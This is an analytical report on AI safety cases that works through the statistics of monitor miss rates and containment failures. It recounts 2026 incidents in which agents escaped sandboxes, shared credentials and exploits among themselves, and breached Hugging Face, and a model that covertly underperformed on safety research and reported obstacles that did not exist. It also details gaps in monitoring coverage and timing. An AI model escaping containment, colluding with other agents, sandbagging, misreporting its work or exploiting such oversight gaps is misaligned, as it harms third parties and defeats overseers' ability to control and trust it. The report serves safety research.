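# Safety margins for the assumed reliability of monitoring and containment in AI safety cases

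## What do AI safety cases assume about monitoring and containment?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have long written them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license something. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. These arguments depend heavily on monitoring and containment. Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning, actions or internal activity so that people or software can stop dangerous behaviour. Containment means technical limits on what a model can reach, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the model runs) or a blocked network connection. Both sometimes fail, so a safety case that relies on them contains an estimate, stated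 or unstated, of how often they do. A safety margin is a deliberate allowance for error in that estimate.

### The parts of a safety case

AI researchers borrowed their definition of a safety case from the military. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument for the system's safety, tied to one particular use and the setting in which that use takes place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim that the developer sets out to prove, for instance that risk stays below some threshold. Arguments connect that claim to smaller ones, and evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds, including the model, users and safeguards.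 The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies traditionally assured safety by showing that a design followed specific rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, and the safety case emerged as an alternative. Buhl and colleagues cite work arguing that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review properly. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. The complaint about false assurance probably applies more strongly to AI than to railways, since AI developers have far less operating experience to check their numbers against.

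AISI brought the method into government work on frontier AI in 2024 with a programme of "sketches", which were detailed outlines of how a safety case for more advanced models might run, with guesses where the science was missing. It did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Two developers already had something similar in their policies: Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future tier of models, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case validated by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the safeguards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still described the debate over frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

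### Arguing that a model cannot, and arguing that something would stop it

A developer's simplest argument is that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this argument, total inability, as the first of four categories. The worked sketch by Buhl and colleagues takes the same form, with the developer breaking the claim down into red lines for dangerous capabilities and presenting test results showing that the model crosses none of them. In 2024 AISI considered such arguments sufficient for severe risks like irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities.

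Developers now find it harder to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. A developer that believes this about a model can hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It can still argue that the model will not use them, which is a claim about alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend), or that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, which Clymer and colleagues classify as sufficiently strong control measures.

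In rough outline, a safeguard argument accepts that the model will sometimes attempt something dangerous. It claims that containment blocks most of these attempts, and that the monitor flags most of the rest in time for a person or a program to halt the model before harm follows. Serious harm is therefore rare enough to accept. This conclusion depends on the share of attempts that containment blocks and the share of the remainder that the monitor flags. An inability argument can also fail, if the tests miss something the model can do, but it does not depend on a safeguard working 95 or 99 times out of 100 over years of use, when the model may be looking for the cases where it fails.

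Buhl and colleagues list the effectiveness of safeguards among a safety case's assumptions, the conditions under which the rest of the argument holds. Their sketch includes a buffer for capability gains. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model), plus some further training, and has to write a new safety case once the model's capability exceeds that allowance. The sketch has no similar buffer in case a monitor misses more than expected. This omission matters little in their example, which argues that the model is unable to cause harm and relies little on safeguards, but it would matter much more in a safety case based on safeguards.

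Much of the evidence about safeguards is that a red team tried to break the system and failed. As AISI pointed out early on, this supports the safety case only if the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard. The developer therefore has to argue for the quality of the attack as well as report its result.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

Safeguard arguments matter most during training, when developers know least about how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring in training because it cannot yet count on alignment to prevent harm. As a model gains broader access, according to the paper, the company relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

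OpenAI had proposed safety cases for this stage some weeks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It often involves agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The proposal came about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

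OpenAI's technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing faulty training tasks and penalising models that exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. According to the Indian Express, the automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide what a monitor would later look for. For containment, OpenAI recommends hardening both the sandboxes and the infrastructure that hosts them, and attacking them repeatedly with partly trained versions of the frontier model itself. It also wants records of agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. For monitoring, it recommends a live system with high recall, meaning one that catches a large share of misbehaviour, and an alert that can pause a run automatically.

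卜 describes the procedures around these safeguards in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new security vulnerability threatens to invalidate the argument, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect. 卜 also reports that the high recall applies to known types of misbehaviour. That is a sensible target, but it does not show how the monitor would perform on types that nobody has catalogued.

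The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the use of models inside the company or their release to customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought full adoption of the guidelines would put the field far ahead of where it stood, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

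The accounts of the proposal in The Indian Express and 卜 give no rate at which the monitor may miss dangerous actions or containment may fail, and no numerical limit on the resulting risk. The figures OpenAI has published elsewhere mostly concern speed. Help Net Security reported a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert once a concern surfaces. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) described a system called Control Room that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that refuses all requests if it breaks down. The 35-second cutoff helps only when the monitor has noticed something. OpenAI now requires every research job that runs agents to have a link to an approved safety case in Control Room, so approval of a safety case already determines which of these jobs may run.

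OpenAI has since arranged some outside scrutiny of that earlier step. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors whose work is to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, the evaluation group Apollo Research, will examine four claims, the last of which is that the reasoning behind any subversion by a model "would be detectable". Stating this assumption about monitoring as an explicit claim is progress, but "detectable" could mean nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that developers prove the adequacy of their safeguards at set capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the first such test to focus on monitoring, because the company has found that models become harder to monitor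 as they become more capable. If so, a detection rate measured on one model probably overstates the rate for its successor.

### From words to numbers

Quantifying "detectable" requires three terms. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a running monitor fails to flag (one minus its recall). Coverage is the share of a model's activity on which the safeguard is running. The probability of failure on demand, an engineering term, is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed, for any reason. For monitoring, it is at least as high as the miss rate, and often higher. If a monitor runs on 90% of activity and misses 5% of the dangerous actions there, and dangerous actions are spread evenly, it catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them. Its probability of failure on demand is then 14.5%, almost three times the miss rate.

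OpenAI does look for misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of classifiers that are cheap to run and pick out suspicious activity. A random 5% of what they let through goes to further review. This sample can be used to estimate the classifiers' miss rate, provided that the later reviewers do not overlook the same things. However, frontier reinforcement-learning runs skip this layer and go straight to review by an AI model, so the sample provides no information about the miss rate in the runs that the September proposal covers.

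The acceptance limit is the highest level of risk at which a system may go ahead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states this limit in words, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Buhl and colleagues use a number in their sketch, where a risk becomes unacceptable when the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches 1 in 10 million per year. A safety margin, meaning the gap between the estimated risk and the acceptance limit, can't be calculated when the limit is stated only in words, because both quantities must be on the same scale.

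An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. None of its figures comes from a real developer. Suppose that a company trains a model in a sandbox, with a monitor running on all of its activity, and expects the model to make 20 dangerous attempts a year, such as trying to break into an outside computer. Containment fails 1 time in 100. The monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 20, and whenever it raises a flag, the company stops the model in time. A serious incident happens only when containment fails and the monitor misses the same attempt:

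20 attempts × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 serious incidents a year

The estimated risk is 0.01 incidents a year, or one per century on average. The acceptance limit is 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years, so the safety case passes with a margin of a factor of two.

The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards are independent, meaning that an attempt that defeats containment is no more likely than any other to evade the monitor. It also assumes that the number of attempts, 20, is known. But a company would count attempts largely through its own monitoring, and might never count those the monitor missed. The count also depends on company policy. Mowshowitz's main complaint about OpenAI's guidelines was that he saw nothing in them to make a blocked or abandoned attempt count as an incident. A company that left out such attempts would start from a figure well below 20.

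The choice of limit matters as much as the estimate. If every serious incident in the example could kill a thousand people, and the company adopted the limit from Buhl and colleagues' sketch but kept the monitor and the number of attempts the same, containment would have to fail less than once in 10 million attempts, which is more attempts than any red team could make by hand.

Even with the looser limit, the margin is easy to use up. If the monitor misses 1 action in 10, the estimate doubles to 0.02 and the margin is gone. The same happens if containment fails 1 time in 50, or if the model makes 40 attempts. Smaller errors in the same direction multiply. If both safeguards fail one and a half times as often as the company believes, the result is 0.0225 incidents a year, which is over the limit. Whether a factor of two is enough depends on how far off the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 20 could be.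 The calculation doesn't show this, because a company would get the same 0.01 whether it had measured both rates over thousands of trials or guessed them.

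## How well can testing establish how reliable a safeguard is?

Suppose the company in the invented example measured its two rates. One of its 100 attempts to break out of the sandbox succeeded, and the monitor missed 10 of the 200 dangerous actions it was shown. These results give the rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. Both are the best single estimates from the data, but the samples are so small that a noticeably worse safeguard could have produced the same results by luck.

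### How many tests a claim needs

The arithmetic is simplest for a safeguard that never fails in testing. If it fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 5% has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, so 20 clean tests are weak evidence that the rate is below 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

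(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate of 5%, n is 58.4, so a company needs 59 clean tests to support the claim. For 1%, n is 298.1, so the company needs 299. For small rates, n clean tests support a rate of about 3/n.

If the safeguard fails once during testing, the company needs more than 50% more tests in total to establish the same upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is then the failure rate p at which one failure or none in n tests would be 5% likely, so the equation includes a term for the one failure: (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

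| Failure rate claimed, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

For the containment tests in the example, with 1 failure in 100, the bound is about 4.7%. The same method applied to the monitor's 10 misses in 200 gives about 8.3%. The "95%" describes the method: a company that calculated bounds this way for many safeguards would set them too low at most one time in 20. (A Bayesian analysis, which combines the test data with a prior belief about the rate, can give a different figure.)

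With both rates at their upper bounds, the risk calculation becomes:

20 attempts × 0.047 × 0.083 = 0.078 serious incidents a year

That is almost four times the acceptance limit of 0.02. Assuming that both rates are at their bounds at once is harsh, but the safety case fails even if only containment is. With containment at 4.7% and the monitor still at 5%, the result is 0.047, more than twice the limit. If instead the monitor is at 8.3% and containment stays at 1%, the result is 0.017, which passes. So the company should spend its next testing budget on containment. If it made 600 attempts and 6 succeeded, the estimate would still be 1%, but the bound would fall to just under 2%. Even then, sampling error in one of the two rates could take up the whole margin.

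### Claims of one in 10,000

Showing that containment fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Buhl and colleagues' sketch set a stricter limit of less than one failure in 10 million, which would take about 30 million such tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered reliability requirements such as one failure per billion hours (more than 100,000 years) for critical aircraft systems. They showed that when a system has run for some period without failing, the test evidence alone supports only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. They concluded that testing alone can't establish such high reliability before a system goes into service.

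An AI company could run thirty thousand tests, because it can run many copies of a model at once. But each test has to last long enough for the model to find a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that took an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. A tester who stopped the run after 30 minutes would have recorded that containment worked.

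The tests also have to be independent, which is harder. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or escape from their sandboxes, and a programme like that can produce thousands of attempts. But copies of one model probably try many of the same things. If 3,000 attempts amount to 30 ideas tried 100 times each, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. Thirty tests without a failure support a failure rate of 9.5%, while 3,000 would support 0.1%.

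### When the test cases differ from the real ones

The formula treats each test as a random draw from the attempts that the safeguard will face in use. Those attempts have not happened yet, so companies build test cases from what they have seen or can imagine, which can leave out a lot. When OpenAI gave some employees access to its long-running model, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Sheahan (2026) had already argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

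This error can easily exceed the sampling error. Suppose the 200 actions in the monitor's test all belong to known types, but one real attempt in ten is of a type nobody thought to include, and the monitor misses half of those. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%, and the estimated risk rises to 0.019 a year, almost at the limit. Testing another 2,000 actions of the known types would narrow the uncertainty around the 5% estimate without bringing it closer to 9.5%.

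Companies can make their tests more realistic by replaying real cases. After rebuilding the safeguards for the long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is a sensible check before restoring limited access, but it can't support a strong claim about the miss rate. Even if the set had contained 20 serious actions and the safeguards had caught every one, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 14%. OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident, and NDTV Profit reports that the company's strengthened monitors caught it. That is one successful test, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

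OpenAI notes that a model does not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour when someone replays the situation. If a replay ends without incident, the model may not have attempted anything, in which case the run is not evidence that the monitor works. A company measuring the monitor's reliability therefore has to count only the replays in which the model attempted misbehaviour.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one attempt. In one of OpenAI's examples, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Testing a monitor on single actions gives a miss rate per action, which can't be applied to a task that lasts for days. Anthropic raised a related concern about tests of models themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that an Anthropic paper of November 2026 called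 for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, because single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

Adversarial tests are unrepresentative on purpose, since a red team looks for the cases that a safeguard gets wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The auditors are AI agents that try to draw misbehaviour out of a model. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, they have found cases of a model using someone else's credentials to finish a task, but the method can't show how often this would happen in real use. A safety case needs that frequency, and to get it from an audit, a company must add an argument about how the auditors' cases compare with ordinary ones.

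### Models that recognise tests, and models that adapt

HeadTopics reports that models notice when test data is artificial or the environment is unnatural, and that they recognise tests more often as their capabilities grow. If a model then changes its behaviour, the test results may not reflect what it would do in real use.

Testing could make containment look stronger than it is, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. It could also make containment look weaker, since a model might take the test for a hacking exercise and push harder against the safeguard than it would in ordinary work. Running more tests doesn't help, because even 30,000 recognisable tests only measure how the safeguard performs against a model that knows it is being tested.

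Training can also change how a model behaves towards a monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting), most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. For this reason, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* calls the disappearance of visible misbehaviour ambiguous. The model may have stopped misbehaving or become better at concealing it.

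In the running example, the model makes 20 attempts a year, and the monitor flags 19 of them. Suppose the company trains the model until the flags stop. This could happen in two ways, which the company can't tell apart by counting flags. If training has eliminated the 19 visible attempts, one invisible attempt is left, and the risk is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 incidents a year. That is the same as before, even though the monitor's miss rate has risen from 5% to 100% because it misses the only remaining attempt. If the model has instead learned to make all 20 attempts invisibly, the risk is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 incidents a year, ten times the limit.

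OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping its misalignment monitors out of the training signal. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data, according to NDTV Profit. The model therefore gains nothing through this route by hiding misconduct from the monitor, and a miss rate estimated in one month is more likely to hold in the next.

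A bound on a safeguard's failure rate strictly applies only to the version that the company tested. Companies keep changing their models, and during reinforcement learning a model changes continually. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI says that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for the next. To support a 1% failure rate separately for each of ten versions, a company would need 2,990 tests without a failure. It could use fewer if it argued that the versions are similar, but it would have to defend that argument.

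The monitor can change too. The technology site Diario TI (2026) reports that monitors using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors using its GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna models. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to the monitoring prompt, which its staff had optimised for Sol. So a company that changes its monitoring model or prompt may need to measure the monitor's miss rate again.

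### Serious behaviour with few real examples

To measure a monitor's miss rate, a company needs to show it examples of dangerous actions, and it may have no real examples of the most serious kinds. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT 5 4 to monitor AI agents* summarises results from OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in March 2026. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as circumventing restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic. Scheming, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had not appeared in real use, only in synthetic tests.

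OpenAI could therefore test its monitor on those three kinds only with constructed cases. These are much better than nothing, and they let a company run the thousands of tests that a low bound requires, but they may not be representative, for the reasons described above. The record of no real cases also comes partly from the monitor itself, and a monitor that missed every instance of sabotage would have produced the same record. A commenter on *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents* asked for a breakdown of results from common behaviours to ones never observed. If the breakdown included counts, readers could see how many real cases support each claim about detection.

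### Measurements of how well monitors can read a model

Monitoring depends on a property researchers call monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

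Early results on chain-of-thought monitoring were encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI found that models often stated outright in their reasoning that they intended to cheat, and a second model could read this. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* covers research in which this kind of monitoring stayed effective as long as the task required multi-step reasoning. It also covers an experiment in which researchers trained models to acknowledge in their reasoning when they were exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the share of undetected exploitation fell from 88% to 6%. Training can evidently change monitorability a great deal, presumably in either direction.

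More recent measurements are worse. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined how a monitor performed on one incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The monitor probably accepted the model's justifications for its actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports similar research, which found that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

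If all of those actions deserved a flag, the miss rate was 99% with the reasoning and 50% without it. In the running example, these rates would give about 0.2 and 0.1 serious incidents a year, or ten and five times the limit. Neither figure can be carried over to a safety case for another system, because the actions all came from one incident and were surely related to each other. But the result does show that a miss rate depends on the particular combination of model, monitor and evidence, so a company that tests one combination and runs another has not measured the miss rate of the safeguard it uses.

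Monitorability seems to have fallen again with GPT-6 Astra. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that when employees gave Astra safety research to do, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not behaved this way.

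OpenAI confirmed the pattern with a method that did not depend on the monitors. It gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities work, and scored the results against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 10% of the requirements under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suspects that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly. For estimating a miss rate, the motive matters less than the fact that researchers noticed something the monitors had missed. This kind of comparison can show that misses exist even when every transcript looks innocent. It can't identify which transcripts contain them, so it doesn't produce a miss rate by itself.

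### What a random sample can reveal about misses

The random 5% sample in OpenAI's October 2026 monitoring system is a different kind of check. The classifiers in the system's first layer are activation probes, which are designed to detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares similar designs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tested. In Google DeepMind's tests on offensive hacking, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. But both companies tested for misuse by people, so their results are little guide to how often probes miss misbehaviour that starts with the model.

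Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its own probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, and that this is why it takes the sample, in which an AI model reviews the agent's conversation, reasoning and use of tools. This is a good statistical design because the cases come from real traffic, so nobody has to construct them, and random selection does not depend on anyone's idea of what looks suspicious.

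A company could use such a sample to estimate how often its probes miss dangerous actions. Suppose the probes flag 140 actions that turn out to be dangerous, and the reviewer finds 3 more in the 5% sample of unflagged traffic. The probes then missed an estimated 60 dangerous actions (3 × 20) out of 200, a miss rate of 30%. Because 3 is a small count, the true number of misses could be as high as about 150, which would put the miss rate above 50%.

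If the reviewer finds nothing in the sample, the company can use the formula for clean tests again. Each missed action has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all of K missed actions do so is 0.95^K. This drops below 5% when K reaches 59. A clean sample therefore rules out 59 or more misses, however much traffic there was. For a kind of misbehaviour that occurs thousands of times a month, that is very informative. It is much less use for rare and serious behaviour. In the running example there are only 20 attempts a year, and even if the probes missed all 20, there would be a 36% chance that the sample contained none of them. (If an attempt extends over several items of traffic, each with its own chance of selection, the odds improve.)

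The reviewer will miss some cases too. If it catches four in five, the estimate of 60 misses should be 75. If the reviewer and the probes both overlook a type of misbehaviour, a larger sample won't reveal it. A reviewer that sees different evidence would help. For sensitive work, OpenAI's final layer compares the agent's conversation records with network logs and other system data, according to NDTV Profit. A company that did this for a random sample of unflagged activity could find misses that don't show up in the transcripts.

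OpenAI does not run the probes on internal use of Codex, its coding agent, or on frontier reinforcement-learning runs. In both cases the misses that matter are the reviewer's, so the company needs a separate check on the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation methods, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. As Diario TI points out, it does not publish the detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound.

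Anthropic monitors part of its internal traffic only by reviewing a random 0.2% sample, Diario TI reports. Even if the sample contains no dangerous actions, that traffic could still contain up to about 1,500, mostly because the other 99.8% goes unexamined.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators separately test the claims that monitors run in every internal setting (coverage), that they would detect a rogue deployment (detection), and that they are trustworthy. Google DeepMind's plan, as Diario TI describes it, measures coverage, detection and response time.

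Response time can matter more than the miss rate. OpenAI lets alerts wake staff at any hour only for frontier training, because of false alarms. Diario TI reports that alerts about other traffic go out during working hours and are switched off for internal Codex use. If staff work a 40-hour week and attempts are spread evenly over the week, 76% of attempts would fall outside working hours. A monitor with a 5% miss rate that depended entirely on a prompt human response would then have a probability of failure on demand of 77%. Automatic responses can greatly reduce this probability. Some critical alerts at OpenAI can already pause the work without waiting for anyone, and the company is developing a safeguard that would stop an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A safety case that relied on these pauses would also need test results for them.

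## What did the failures of 2026 show about assumed reliability?

The calculations so far give the monitor some chance of catching each dangerous action, but a monitor that isn't running can't catch anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from inside an evaluation that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. Over the following months OpenAI and other developers disclosed several more failures. These cases are the best evidence on how safeguards fail in practice, although most of what outsiders know comes from the companies responsible.

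### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox. There was already some reason to doubt that a sandbox would hold. KQED reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had escaped from an isolated system and sent a message out, after a researcher challenged it to do so.

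The agents in the ExploitGym runs, most of them powered by an unreleased research model, exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service they could reach from the sandbox. By 8 July they had reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their test questions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

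OpenAI had also assumed that these agents would work alone, but they left each other messages on the internal service and passed on credentials and working exploits. This undermines the running example's assumption that each of the 20 attempts a year has its own 1% chance of escaping, which gives 0.2 escapes a year on average. If the first agent to escape tells the others how, and every later attempt that year succeeds, the average rises to almost 2. If the monitor still misses 1 in 20, the risk is about 0.1 serious incidents a year, five times the acceptance limit. A company can interrupt this by closing the hole, but after OpenAI closed one set of holes on 5 and 6 July, the agents had found another way out by 8 July.

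Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, from a conventional cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

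### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

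A week later, heavy agent activity took the service offline. Responders shut it down after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

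The June alert is a problem for any safety case that treats detection as prevention. The tool worked and people investigated promptly, but the run continued. In the running example, the company stops the model every time the monitor raises a flag. That assumption is about staff and procedures, so no test of the monitor can support it.

OpenAI's account of these weeks has had little outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published an analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

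Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the research model, removed the internal service from the environment and put untrusted code behind two separate layers of network controls. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the run. It may be the most valuable change, because it helps even if the monitors get no better at detection.

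### The replay of the July incident

To see whether its expanded monitoring system would have helped, OpenAI ran it on a replay of the recorded activity. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune. So the missing coverage in July probably mattered a great deal.

However, OpenAI ran this test itself on a known case, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. By then OpenAI had spent months studying the incident and, in its retrospective reviews, had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If any of those improvements carried over into the system used in the replay, the result is even weaker evidence of how the system would handle something new.

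A replay can't test how staff would have responded either. OpenAI believes that staff would have had time to intervene, and 30 hours seems enough if somebody reads the alert. But the breach began on a Saturday, so the alert would have arrived on the Thursday or Friday. If everything had happened a day later, the alert could have arrived on Friday night. If OpenAI's working-hours limit on most alerts covers evaluations, staff would not have seen it until Monday, after a breach on Sunday.

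### The training run in September

During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days to strengthen containment, and resumed on 1 October.

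The monitoring worked well here, and this success is much better evidence than the replay because the model was acting live and nobody knew in advance what it would do. But the assumption about containment failed again, less than a month after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation for its research systems. An attempt to fix a safeguard doesn't justify restoring the old estimate of its reliability, let alone adopting a higher one.

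OpenAI's misalignment monitors were running in September but not in July, so coverage, rather than greater sensitivity, could explain most of the difference between the 11 days in July and the 15 minutes in September. A quick alert also doesn't guarantee that the company stops the model in time. A safety case that relies on an 18-minute delay before human review needs an argument about how much damage the model could do in those 18 minutes, and in the minutes or hours the reviewer then needs to decide.

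### Evaluations with no working containment

In some cases the testers had left the environment open, so the model did not have to break out. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one such case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular believed its hacking exercises were isolated from the internet, but it had misconfigured the environment. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and the model exploited the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

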